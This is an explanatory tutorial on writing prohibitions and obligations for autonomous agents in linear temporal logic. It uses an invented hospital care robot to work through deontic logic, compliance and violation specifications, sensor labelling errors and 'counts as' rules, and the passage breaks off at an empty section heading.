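# Writing Ethical Prohibitions and Obligations for Autonomous Agents in Linear Temporal Logic

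## Linear temporal logic and the vocabulary of norms

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must hold over a sequence of steps. It extends propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", with operators for later steps, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An engineer can use these to write that a machine never does a certain thing, or that one event always leads to another, and a computer can check the statement against a record of what the machine did. Many ethical rules take one of these forms. "Never give a patient a drug that nobody prescribed" applies at every step, and "if a patient falls, alert a nurse" requires one event to follow another. Researchers have therefore used LTL to write rules for autonomous agents, meaning robots and programs that choose their own actions.

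Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of program verification, which means proving that software does what it should. Amir Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that a program's correctness reduces to invariance, a property that holds throughout execution, and eventuality, a guarantee that one situation leads sooner or later to another. Earlier methods dealt with programs that compute an answer and stop. Pnueli's framework also covered programs meant to keep running, such as an operating system, and his example of correctness for one is that it grants every request that arrives. He used only two operators, always and eventually, adapted from philosophers' tense logic. The operator "until" goes back to Hans Kamp's 1968 dissertation, and the first explicit axioms for LTL date from 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. Pnueli mentioned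 that his framework also covered programs that drive robots, but its application to norms came later. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, described a decade of renewed interest in temporal logic as a language for norms on software agents and business processes, and guessed that its success in industrial verification was one cause. He doubted that the logic suits norms at all, since people can violate an obligation without breaking the system it belongs to. Whether a formula can express an obligation is still disputed.

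### Steps, propositions and traces

LTL treats time as a sequence of separate steps, numbered from 0. Whoever writes the formulas chooses what a step represents, such as a second, a decision by the agent or an entry in a log. A proposition is a statement, named by a letter, that is either true or false at each step. A trace represents one course of events by listing, for each step in order, the propositions that are true. Any proposition not listed for a step is false at that step.

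Take an invented care robot on a hospital ward, with three propositions:

- e = "the robot gives a drug that is not prescribed"
- a = "a patient has fallen"
- b = "a nurse has been alerted"

One afternoon on the ward produces this trace:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and all later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | a | none | b | none |

A patient falls at step 1 and the robot notifies a nurse at step 3. Here a and b are each true only at the step when their event is recorded, so b is false again at step 4 even though the nurse still knows about the fall.

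### The operators and their truth conditions

The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) come from propositional logic. A formula with → is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A formula with temporal operators can be true at one step of a trace and false at another. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and i is the step at which the formula is evaluated.

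| Formula | True at step i exactly when | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ is true at every step j ≥ i | always φ |
| F φ | φ is true at some step j ≥ i | eventually φ |
| X φ | there is a step i + 1, and φ is true at it | φ at the next step |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j | φ until ψ, and ψ does come |
| φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i | φ until ψ, but ψ may never come ("weak until") |
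| φ R ψ | at every step j ≥ i, either ψ is true or φ was true at some step from i up to but not including j | ψ must hold up to and including the step where φ first comes, and forever if φ never comes ("φ releases ψ") |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0.

In the trace of the afternoon on the ward, e is absent at steps 0 to 3 and nothing is true afterwards. So ¬e is true at every step and the trace satisfies G ¬e, meaning the robot never gave an unprescribed drug. F b requires b to be true at only one step. Since b is true at step 3, F b is true at step 0, but it is false at step 4 because no alert occurs from then on. Step 3 is enough to establish F b at step 0 whatever happens later, whereas the verdict on G ¬e also relies on nothing happening after step 3.

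Pnueli's requirement on operating systems combines the two operators in the form G(p → F q), which he took to mean that whenever p is true, a state in which q is true will eventually follow. Replacing the request p with a fall a, and the grant q with an alert b, gives G(a → F b). The afternoon's trace satisfies this formula, since a is true only at step 1 and b is true at step 3.

"Later" here includes the present. Pnueli counted the present as part of the future, and computer scientists have mostly done the same, while philosophers often prefer a strict reading that excludes it. Under Pnueli's convention, G ¬e forbids the drug at the current step as well as at later ones, and an alert at the same step as the fall counts as following it.

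A rule against false alarms shows how U, W and R differ. Suppose the ward wants no alert before there has been a fall. The formula ¬b U a, "no alert until a fall", is true on the afternoon's trace, where b is false at step 0 and a is true at step 1. But it is false on a quiet day, when nobody falls and the robot alerts nobody, because U requires its second part to come true. That makes it a poor rule, since the robot could obey it only if a patient fell. The weak version, ¬b W a, is true on the quiet day. The release version, a R ¬b, is also true then, but it requires ¬b to hold at the step of the first fall as well. A robot that registers the first fall and alerts a nurse in the same step would satisfy ¬b W a but violate a R ¬b.

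Most of these operators can be defined from the others. F φ is ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true; G φ is ¬F ¬φ; and φ R ψ is ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). People keep the full set because it makes formulas easier to read.

### Traces that end

In standard LTL, every trace is infinite. That suits an operating system, which ideally runs forever, but a care robot works in shifts. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but is interpreted over finite traces, so "every step j ≥ i" and "some step j ≥ i" in the truth conditions range only over the steps up to the last one. The reference for LTLf is *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), in which De Giacomo and Vardi observed that researchers in planning and business processes had been applying LTL to finite traces with little discussion of what changes.

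Suppose the robot's shift ends at step 2, one step after the fall, and nobody has told a nurse. In LTLf the formula F b is false, because b appears in none of the trace's three steps. In LTL its truth depends on how the record is continued. F b is false if only empty steps follow forever, but true if another robot raises the alarm in the next shift. More generally, a duty to do something eventually can never fail at any particular moment on an endless trace, because there is always more time to do it. An agent with bounded episodes needs a verdict when each episode ends, and LTLf provides one by making the end of the trace the deadline.

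The change makes every formula that begins with X false at the last step, since there is no next step. For example, G(a → X ¬e) means "after a fall, no unprescribed drug at the next step". If a patient falls at the last step of a shift, the robot breaks this rule even if it does nothing. Replacing X ¬e with ¬X e fixes the rule, because ¬X e is true when there is no next step.

Nesting "always" and "eventually" directly is riskier. Over infinite traces, G F b means that alerts recur forever, and F G b means that from some point on b is true at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi show that over finite traces both formulas mean only that b is true at the last step. If someone wrote G F b to make the robot check in with a nurse repeatedly during a shift, the robot could comply by calling once as it switched off. Formulas with → between the two operators don't have this problem. G(a → F b) still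 means that an alert comes at or after every fall, before the trace ends.

A system built for infinite traces can also handle finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi's translation adds a proposition, Tail, that is true at every real step and false at the padding steps that follow. It then rewrites the formula so that only the real steps affect whether it holds.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

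None of the operators so far means "ought". That word belongs to deontic logic, which studies what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A norm is a rule that gives something one of these three statuses. Norms need not be moral. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn from reward, counts traffic laws and queuing as norms, as well as fairness in decisions.

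O p means "it is obligatory that p". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the ban on unprescribed drugs is O ¬e. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in the chapter *The Analysis of Norms* of *Norm and Action* (1963), treats it as obvious that what one ought to leave undone is what one must not do. O p does not imply that p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents this as the plainest difference between obligation and necessity, since whatever is necessary happens, but obligations are sometimes not met.

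Permission is harder to define, and von Wright changed his mind about it. In his earlier work, an act was permitted if no norm forbade it. He came to think that this definition conflates two situations, because nobody can list all possible acts in advance and authorities never consider most of them. He therefore called an act weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if the authority's norms also cover it. If the ward's rules do not mention curtains, the robot has a weak permission to open them.

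Later writers use strong permission more specifically, to mean an explicit exception. *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, builds on this idea, so that a thing is obligatory only if no strong permission makes an exception for it. In Governatori's example, an imaginary privacy act forbids the collection of personal information, but a permission overrides the ban when a court order authorises the collection. This sense is more useful for rules that an agent has to follow, so "strong permission" will mean an explicit permission that makes an exception to a prohibition or obligation.

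Many duties hold only in certain circumstances. The notation O(b|a) stands for a conditional obligation, in which b is obligatory when the condition a, called the trigger, holds. On the ward, O(b|a) means that once a patient has fallen, a nurse ought to be told. It does not imply that patients ought to fall, or that the robot should call a nurse when nobody has fallen. One well-known account ranks possible worlds, or complete ways things might go, from better to worse, and treats O(b|a) as true when b is true in all the best worlds where a is true. This ranking does not include timing, so O(b|a) leaves open whether the alert is due at once or by the end of the shift. A temporal formula has to specify which.

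### What makes a norm hard

A norm is hard if the agent may not violate it to complete its task or for any other gain. If the ban on unprescribed drugs is hard, the agent may not breach it to save any amount of time on the medication round. Some moral theories contain rules of this kind. Kant held that one may not lie even to prevent a murder, and an absolute prohibition on torture holds however large the expected benefit. Hard norms resemble these moral rules only in excluding such trade-offs, since an engineer can impose a hard norm for legal or commercial reasons without taking a view on whether morality contains absolutes.

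The operator G ("always") does not make a norm hard. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot a set of norms as LTL formulas, among them G ¬robotDamaged, which has the same form as G ¬e. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting humans come to injury. The robot could suspend any norm for a step, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. Before any discounting of later penalties, suspending the injury norm for one step therefore carries the same penalty as suspending the cleaning norm for 40,000 steps. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) still uses this weighted approach. The agent's beliefs help settle which conditional norms apply, and it then picks the decision with the smallest weighted total of violations.

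Ranking values comes closer to making a ban hard. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write a robot's values as LTLf formulas and sort them into levels. The robot compares two plans on the top level first and looks at a lower level only if the plans tie on everything above it, so success at a lower level cannot make up for a loss at a higher one. The designer also chooses a level for the robot's own goals. Goals placed at the top outrank every value, so the paper suggests restricting the choice so that a goal cannot override safety values. If G ¬e ranks above the robot's task, the ban is hard in the sense defined here, but the robot could still violate it to satisfy a conflicting value that ranks at least as high.

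## Deciding what the formula stands for

Suppose a hospital has the rule "if a patient falls, alert a nurse", and an engineer wants an LTL formula for it. Before anyone can judge whether a formula is right, the engineer has to decide what it means for the formula to be true. The formula could stand for the obligation itself, so that it is true when the robot ought to alert a nurse. It could instead describe the traces on which the robot keeps the rule, or the traces on which the robot breaks it. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) uses the term explicit representation for trying to write the obligation itself, and implicit representation for describing the traces on which the robot keeps the rule.

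### Why G does not mean "obligatory"

Explicit representation is tempting because G resembles O. Standard deontic logic, the most studied formal system for obligation, treats O p as true when p holds in every acceptable world, and P p ("p is permitted") as true when p holds in at least one. Replacing acceptable worlds with steps gives the truth conditions of G p and F p. The operators in each pair are duals, since P p is equivalent to ¬O ¬p and F p is equivalent to ¬G ¬p. The standard axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, O p → P p, also has a valid counterpart, G p → F p.

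But if O is G, then P must be F, and F p means that p will happen. Let c = "the robot opens the curtains", and suppose the ward has no rule about curtains. If the robot never opens them, F c is false and G ¬c is true, so opening them would count as forbidden. If the robot gives an unprescribed drug, F e is true, so giving it would count as permitted. An action would be permitted if the robot ever did it and forbidden otherwise. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, defend LTL as a language for norms, but they agree that this translation fails and say nobody should have expected it to work.

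The translation also goes wrong when the robot breaks a rule. A robot that gives an unprescribed drug breaches a ban that is in force at the time, which deontic logic can express as O ¬e ∧ e. As Governatori points out, the LTL counterpart G ¬e ∧ e is always false, because G ¬e covers the present step. Suppose the robot gives such a drug at step 5 and never again. G ¬e is then false at steps 0 to 5 and true from step 6 on. If the formula stood for the ban, the ban would come into force only at step 6, after the robot had broken it.

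Both failures occur because the later steps of a trace are what actually happens, whereas the acceptable worlds of deontic logic need not include the actual one. Languages that express obligation directly therefore add a way to refer to alternatives. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds a relation between situations to the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions. A door ought to be locked if it is locked in every situation that the relation picks out, even if it is open now. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (2025) briefly describes another such language, Normative Temporal Logic. This logic starts from computation-tree logic, which has quantifiers over the courses of events that could follow from a state, and replaces those quantifiers with operators for obligation and permission. LTL has no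 such quantifiers and evaluates formulas on one trace at a time.

### The impossibility theorem

G might be the wrong formula to represent an obligation, and Neufeld and colleagues set out to prove that no LTL formula is the right one. Under their definition of compliance, a step violates O(b|a) if a is true and b is false at that step, and a trace complies if it contains no such step. The negation ¬O(b|a), "b is not obligatory when a holds", is a permission to leave b undone. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with ¬O(b|a).

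Now suppose that some LTL formula, here called Ω, is the obligation O(b|a). The paper sets two conditions on it:

- Representation: Ω directly represents the proposition O(b|a).
- Matching: a trace satisfies Ω exactly when it complies with O(b|a).

It also assumes that there is at least one obligation with which some trace complies. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Take such an obligation O(b|a) and a trace σ that complies with it. On the ward, a day when nobody falls will do.
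2. By the matching condition, σ satisfies Ω.
3. Since Ω represents "b is obligatory when a holds", ¬Ω represents "b is not obligatory when a holds".
4. σ complies with ¬O(b|a), because no trace can violate a permission.
5. Therefore σ satisfies ¬Ω.
6. So σ satisfies both Ω and ¬Ω, which is impossible.

Line 5 moves from complying with ¬O(b|a) to satisfying a formula, but the matching condition allows that move only for O(b|a). This gap matters because G(a → b) meets the matching condition as stated, and no contradiction follows.

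Extending the matching condition to permissions repairs and shortens the proof. Every trace complies with the permission, so every trace satisfies ¬Ω. No trace satisfies Ω, so no trace complies with the obligation, contrary to the assumption. The argument uses no temporal operators, so it would also rule out an obligation formula in any language whose formulas are true or false of single traces and whose negation swaps true and false.

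A defender of explicit representation could still reject the extension by denying that a permission is true whenever a trace complies with it. Neufeld and colleagues themselves separate truth from compliance, remarking that O(b|a) and the permission to omit b cannot both be true, though a single trace can comply with both. Their theorem excludes a formula whose truth means compliance for both obligations and permissions, but not one that is true when an obligation is in force, whether or not the robot meets it.

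Two wards could have exactly the same events, step by step, while only one has the rule about falls. Their traces over a, b and e would be identical, so any formula built from a, b and e would have the same truth value on both. Yet the robot would have a duty to alert a nurse only on the ward with the rule. The engineer could add a proposition r = "the fall rule is in force", but someone would have to use information from outside the trace to decide when r is true, and the temporal operators would add nothing to its meaning.

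Philosophers disagree about whether norms can be true. Von Wright, in *Norms Language and Truth*, another chapter of *Norm and Action*, holds that commands, permissions and prohibitions that one party issues to another have no truth value. The words "You may park your car in front of my house" are neither true nor false when they grant permission, but when they report a regulation, they are true if that regulation exists. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* argues instead that a norm's content is a proposition, which becomes true when someone issues the norm in the right circumstances. The engineer doesn't need to settle this, because on either account, whether the robot ought to alert a nurse depends on what someone has issued or on which rules exist, and a trace of falls and alerts doesn't record either.

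### Compliance and violation specifications

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which uses a logic-programming language, also starts from the view that norms are not true or false, and treats an obligation as a constraint on which worlds are acceptable. Implicit representation similarly treats it as a constraint on traces. Neufeld and colleagues drop the representation condition and keep the matching condition, which they use to define a compliance specification as a formula that is true of exactly the traces on which nobody breaks the norm. The compliance specification for O(b|a) is G(a → b). The ban on unprescribed drugs has no trigger, so its compliance specification is G ¬e.

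The formula G ¬e, which failed as a translation of "it is forbidden that e", is the same here, but its interpretation has changed. When the robot gives an unprescribed drug, G ¬e is false, which now means that this trace contains a breach. The ban stays in force because the formula was not meant to represent it.

A violation specification is true of exactly the traces on which someone breaks the norm. Given a compliance specification, the engineer obtains it by negation:

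¬G(a → b) ≡ F ¬(a → b) ≡ F(a ∧ ¬b)

Both equivalences follow from the definitions of G and →. The result is true when, at some step, a patient has fallen and there is no alert.

Both formulas require the alert at the same step as the fall. On the afternoon described earlier, a patient fell at step 1 and the robot alerted a nurse at step 3, so F(a ∧ ¬b) is true and the robot broke the rule. If the hospital meant to allow a later alert, both formulas have to change.

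| Rule | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Never give an unprescribed drug | G ¬e | F e |
| Alert a nurse at the step of a fall | G(a → b) | F(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Alert a nurse at or after a fall | G(a → F b) | F(a ∧ G ¬b) |

For a single norm, the compliance formula and the violation formula each determine the other, but they behave differently when an engineer combines several norms. Joining compliance specifications with ∧ gives a formula that is true when the robot has kept every rule. If that formula is false, it doesn't show which rule the robot broke. Separate violation specifications do, although each shows only that the robot broke a rule, not how many times. For example, F e is true of a trace with one unprescribed drug and also of a trace with two.

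Some norms have no compliance specification in LTL, as Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge, because LTL cannot describe every set of traces. A standard example is a rule that requires something at every even-numbered step and leaves the odd-numbered steps free.

### Anderson's reduction of obligation to sanction

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use violation specifications to penalise an agent during training. They trace the idea of representing a norm by its violation to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, and cite his 1958 paper *A Reduction of Deontic Logic to Alethic Modal Logic*. Alethic modal logic is the logic of necessity and possibility. Anderson proposed to define "ought" within it by adding one constant, s, for a sanction. As Smiley puts it in *Relative necessity*, an obligatory action is one whose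 omission entails the sanction, and a forbidden action is one whose commission does. With □ for "necessarily", the definition is:

O p = □(¬p → s)

Unlike G p, this formula can be true when p is false. If the robot fails to do p, s becomes true and the obligation remains. Anderson also added the axiom ¬□s, which means that the sanction is not inevitable. Without it, s could be necessary, and then everything would be obligatory. The axiom also rules out conflicting obligations. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, then ¬p → s and p → s would both hold necessarily. One of p and ¬p is always true, so s would be necessary, contrary to the axiom.

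The idea predates Anderson. Hilpinen and McNamara, in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, find it in Leibniz, who defined the obligatory as what is necessary for being a good person. Stig Kanger reached an equivalent definition in the 1950s, in which p is obligatory if it follows from the requirements of morality.

Whether Anderson explained obligation in other terms depends on what s means. If s means "someone has violated a requirement", then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition seems to presuppose the notion it is meant to explain. Reading s as liability to punishment looks less circular, but it is doubtful that having a duty is the same as being liable to punishment for neglecting it. Anderson kept revising the proposal. According to *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008), Anderson's 1967 version replaced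 the sanction with a constant V, for "the violation" or "the bad thing", and used a stricter kind of "if … then" from relevance logic, which requires a connection between the two parts of a conditional.

The circularity isn't a problem for an engineer, who isn't trying to explain what obligation is. F(a ∧ ¬b) refers only to falls and alerts, and the hospital has already decided that a fall without an alert counts as a breach. The formula also contains no □, since a violation specification is tested on one trace, while Anderson's definition ranges over possible worlds.

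### What the choice means in practice

On this interpretation, negating a compliance specification never gives a permission. Suppose the hospital lifts its ban on unprescribed drugs for a supervised trial, and an engineer records the change by replacing G ¬e with its negation, F e. Software that makes the robot satisfy its formulas will then make it give an unprescribed drug at some point. To lift the ban, the engineer has to delete G ¬e. A permission on its own excludes no traces, so its compliance specification is the always-true formula ⊤. Permissions affect a specification only when they make exceptions to other rules, and Governatori disagrees with Alechina and colleagues about how to encode such exceptions in an imaginary privacy act.

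The formula also leaves out much of what makes a rule a norm. In *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright lists six parts of a prescription: its character (whether it commands, permits or prohibits), its content, its condition of application, the authority that issues it, the subjects it addresses and the occasions it covers. In G(a → b), b gives the content, a the condition and G the occasions. No symbol marks the formula as a command, so its character depends on the decision to use it as a compliance specification. The authority is missing, and so is the subject, because b is true no matter who alerts the nurse.

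The formula also omits the reasons for the rule. Von Wright separates why someone may or must do a thing, which one can answer by citing a norm, from why the norm was issued, which one answers by giving the authority's aims. G ¬e contains neither answer. A hospital might ban unprescribed drugs to prevent dangerous interactions or to limit its legal liability, and the formula would be the same. If a doctor then gives the robot an unrecorded spoken order, those two aims could lead to different answers about whether the drug counts as prescribed. The engineer needs a separate record of who issued the rule and why.

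## Choosing the propositions

Much of the ethical judgement goes into defining the propositions. For example, whether a doctor's unrecorded spoken order makes a drug "prescribed" depends on how e is defined, not on the formula G ¬e. No LTL formula can distinguish two events if the same propositions are true of both, and an event that no proposition covers can't affect whether a formula is satisfied.

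### From situations to labels

A labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it. Neufeld and colleagues write it as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP is the set of propositions and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. If s is the state in which a patient has just fallen and nobody has raised the alarm, then L(s) = {a}. Applying L to each state of an afternoon in turn produces the afternoon's trace.

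On a real ward, L would be a collection of cameras, barcode scanners, classifiers and database queries. It may also need information that the robot doesn't use for its own task. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that serves drinks at a party and may not give alcohol to minors. The robot represents where the drinks and the people are, but not anyone's identity or age. A separate component with its own information about the party evaluates the rule and rewards the robot for complying. Similarly, the care robot's camera can identify a drug and a patient, but only the hospital's records show whether a doctor prescribed the drug for that patient.

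### When a label is wrong

Most research on training agents with LTL assumes that L makes no mistakes, and *PlatoLTL* (2026) acknowledges making this assumption. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops it and describes a sensor by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects something that is present, and its specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when the thing is absent.

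Suppose the care robot prepares 100,000 doses a year, 200 of them unprescribed because of pharmacy mix-ups. A camera checks each dose, and the robot withholds any the camera flags. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers develop first AI enabled wearable camera to detect drug errors* reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 98.8% for detecting swapped vials, and we assume the robot's camera has the same accuracy.

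- The camera flags 0.996 × 200 ≈ 199 of the unprescribed doses. On average it misses 0.8 a year, and the robot gives those to patients.
- If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss in a year is 1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%.
- The camera also flags 0.012 × 99,800 ≈ 1,198 prescribed doses, so only about 14% of the doses it flags are really unprescribed.

If the same camera supplies the label for e, then e never appears in the record, because the robot gives only the doses that the camera has passed. The recorded trace therefore satisfies G ¬e every year, even though the robot breaks the ban in more than half of all years. To detect these violations, the hospital needs another source of evidence, such as a pharmacist who recounts the stock.

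The figure is only 14% because unprescribed doses are rare. Parac and colleagues get a similar result for a simulated robot looking for coffee machines, which occupy 2 of the 108 cells in an office. Even with 99% sensitivity and specificity, only about 65% of detections are correct.

A second check of every dose would reduce the miss rate from 0.4% to 16 in a million only if the two checks' errors were independent. If the camera misses a vial because its label resembles another one, it will probably miss it again. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that assigns a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats each dig there as fresh evidence, its estimate rises to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7^k after k digs, while the correct figure stays at 30%. Hospital cameras have systematic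 errors too. In an early test described in *Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions*, a single camera missed staff entering the zone around a patient's bed, and the problem lay near the head of the bed.

Published accuracy may also not carry over to a new ward. Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, reviewed 91 studies and found that few had tested a system on outside data or on medicines absent from its training data.

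An agent's own behaviour can affect how often its labels are wrong. Li and colleagues trained a simulated car to fetch a package along a road with a traffic light. The car had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed into the junction. One version of the agent, which treated its classifier's best guess about each proposition as certain, often reversed through the red light because that was faster. Measuring the classifier's error rate on ordinary driving would not have revealed this problem.

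### States, events and actions

Even a perfectly accurate labelling function can record the wrong kind of proposition. A proposition can describe a state ("a patient is on the floor"), an event (a change between two steps, such as "a patient has fallen"), or an action ("the robot gives a drug").

Suppose the ward's cameras report only the state f = "a patient is on the floor". The formula G(f → b) then requires a new alert at every step while the patient lies there. To require a single alert, the engineer has to recover the event from the state. Păun and Chechik, in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, define the event of A becoming true as ¬A ∧ X A, so a fall is ¬f ∧ X f. They warn that this formula is true one step before the change has happened. G((¬f ∧ X f) → b) would therefore require the robot to alert a nurse while the patient is still standing. The correct version delays the alert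 by one step:

G((¬f ∧ X f) → X b)

This formula still misses two cases. If a patient is already on the floor at step 0, f never changes from false to true, and the robot has no duty to alert anyone. If a second patient falls while the first is still on the floor, f doesn't change either. The engineer can cover both cases by adding a rule for step 0 and using one proposition per patient.

Actions are harder to handle, because L as defined above labels only states. Neufeld and colleagues show what goes wrong with an algorithm that turns a set of norms into an LTL formula. The algorithm goes through every combination of propositions and marks a combination as bad if something is obligatory there but the algorithm can't derive that it is true. The formula then tells the agent to stay out of states with bad combinations. Two rules about driving produce opposite errors:

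- **A duty to stop at a red light.** In a state labelled red_light, stopping is obligatory. But stopping is an action, so no state label records it, and the algorithm marks the state as bad. The formula forbids the car to be at a red light at all, even if it stops.
- **A ban on drinking while driving.** A state labelled driving contains no breach, so the algorithm doesn't mark it. If the driver takes a drink in that state, the formula records nothing wrong.

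One remedy is to describe an action by the states before and after it. Neufeld and colleagues do this for a simulated merchant who gathers resources in a forest divided into cells. When the merchant extracts wood from a tree, the cell that contained a tree now contains wood. "Extract wood" becomes at_tree ∧ X at_wood, meaning that the merchant is at a tree now and at wood at the next step. One of the merchant's rules forbids extracting wood while already carrying some:

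G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood))

Suppose wood is already lying in the neighbouring cell. A merchant who carries wood and walks from the tree into that cell is at a tree at one step and at wood at the next. The formula forbids the walk, although the merchant has cut nothing. As Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge, the translation is too broad whenever another action can cause the same change. It works for picking up wood, because the label at_collected becomes true only after the merchant has picked something up.

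The care robot could have the same problem. Let k mean "the robot is holding an unprescribed drug". If an engineer describes giving such a drug as k ∧ X ¬k, the ban becomes G ¬(k ∧ X ¬k). A robot that has picked up the wrong vial is then forbidden to give it to the patient, but it is also forbidden to return it to the pharmacy, so it has to keep holding the vial.

A better remedy, where the software supports it, is to label transitions instead of states. Parac and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use a labelling function that takes the earlier state, the action and the later state as input. Extracting wood and walking onto wood can then have different labels, as can giving a drug and returning it. The proposition e = "the robot gives a drug that is not prescribed" should therefore label transitions.

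### Doing and allowing

The proposition e names the robot as the one who acts. If the hospital redefined e as "a patient receives an unprescribed drug", a nurse's mistake would violate the robot's rule, G ¬e. Rules about injury involve the same choice. Let h = "a patient is injured" and d = "the robot injures a patient". Whenever d is true, h is also true, so every trace that satisfies G ¬h also satisfies G ¬d. The converse fails when a patient is injured by slipping on a wet floor that the robot had nothing to do with.

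Kasenberg and Scheutz word their norm for the vacuum-cleaning robot as "Do not injure humans (or allow them to be injured)". Their formula requires that at every step, if x is human, x is not injured. It doesn't mention the robot, so an injury violates it whether the robot caused the injury or failed to prevent it.

This wording determines what the robot does in one of their simulations. One room has broken glass on the floor, a human walks in with probability 0.125 at each step, and the robot will damage itself if it vacuums the glass. With the weights described earlier, the penalty is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 for leaving the glass for one step and 200 for vacuuming it, so the robot vacuums it. In another simulation, the robot can warn the human instead, and it interrupts a phone call to do so.

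Suppose the norm had been "the robot injures no human". The robot did not break the glass, so leaving it would breach only the cleaning norm. The paper discounts each step's penalty by 1% relative to the step before, so the total penalty for neglecting that norm forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot would leave the glass.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. A rule that contains only G ¬h does not distinguish between the two. An engineer can include the distinction by using both formulas and ranking G ¬d higher.

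The two formulas make different demands on the care robot:

| Formula | What the robot has to do | Example of a breach | What the label has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬d | Avoid causing injuries | The robot's arm bruises a patient | That someone is injured and that the robot caused it |
| G ¬h | Prevent injuries from any cause | A patient slips while the robot is on another floor | That someone is injured |

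G ¬h is easier to label but harder to obey. A robot following it might abandon its medication round to patrol for wet floors, and could still violate it because of harm it could not prevent. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a small robot that Winfield programmed to stop another robot, standing in for a human, from falling into a hole. It succeeded every time with one stand-in. He then ran 33 trials in which two stand-ins headed for danger at about the same time, and in almost half of them the robot saved neither.

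G ¬d requires less of the robot, but someone has to judge whether the robot caused an injury. If a patient trips over the robot's charging cable, it isn't obvious whether the robot injured the patient. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) separates directives about conduct, which an observer can assess as the agent acts, from judgements about outcomes, which may come late and be uncertain or hard to attribute. A hospital that wants some protection against harm that the robot allows could therefore require specific conduct, such as reporting every wet floor that the robot detects. The robot can always report what it detects, and the hospital can check a log to see whether it did.

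For the duty to alert a nurse, leaving the agent out of b is probably right, since the hospital wants a nurse to know about the fall and doesn't mind who tells her.

### "Counts as" rules

Sensors detect barcodes, positions and sounds, but ethical rules are written with words such as "harm", "deception" and "prescribed". A "counts as" rule, also called a constitutive norm, connects sensor data to these words. Neufeld and colleagues write C(X, Y|Z) for "X counts as Y in context Z". They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, such as ink on a form, and institutional facts, such as the existence of a prescription, which depend on "counts as" rules.

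One of the merchant's obligations is to be environmentally friendly, but no label records that directly, so a chain of rules defines it. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, and deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly. In another version of the game, giving one's inventory to attacking bandits counts as negotiating. The algorithm applies these rules to produce a formula about trees, wood and inventories that doesn't mention "deforestation". Its guarantee for norms on states holds only if every term in the norms is a label or is defined in terms of labels.

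Changing a "counts as" rule can change what the agent may do without changing the obligation. When Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, the merchant's formula gained a second ban, on extracting wood, while the wording of the obligation to be environmentally friendly stayed the same.

For a ban on deceiving patients, the hospital might start with the rule that telling a patient "a nurse is coming" counts as deception if nobody has alerted a nurse. This rule misses statements that are true but misleading, and silence when a patient asks about a side effect. In both cases the robot deceives someone and the trace shows no breach, just as a breach goes unrecorded when a camera misses a vial. Whether an honest mistake counts as deception also depends on what the robot knew. Better sensors won't fix these gaps, because the hospital must first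 decide what deception includes.

The hospital must also decide whether the doctor's spoken order counts as a prescription. It could accept a spoken order in an emergency if a second clinician confirms it, or accept only an entry in the patient's record. The formula is G ¬e under either rule, but only the first lets the robot give the drug on a confirmed spoken order in an emergency.

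## Writing a prohibition

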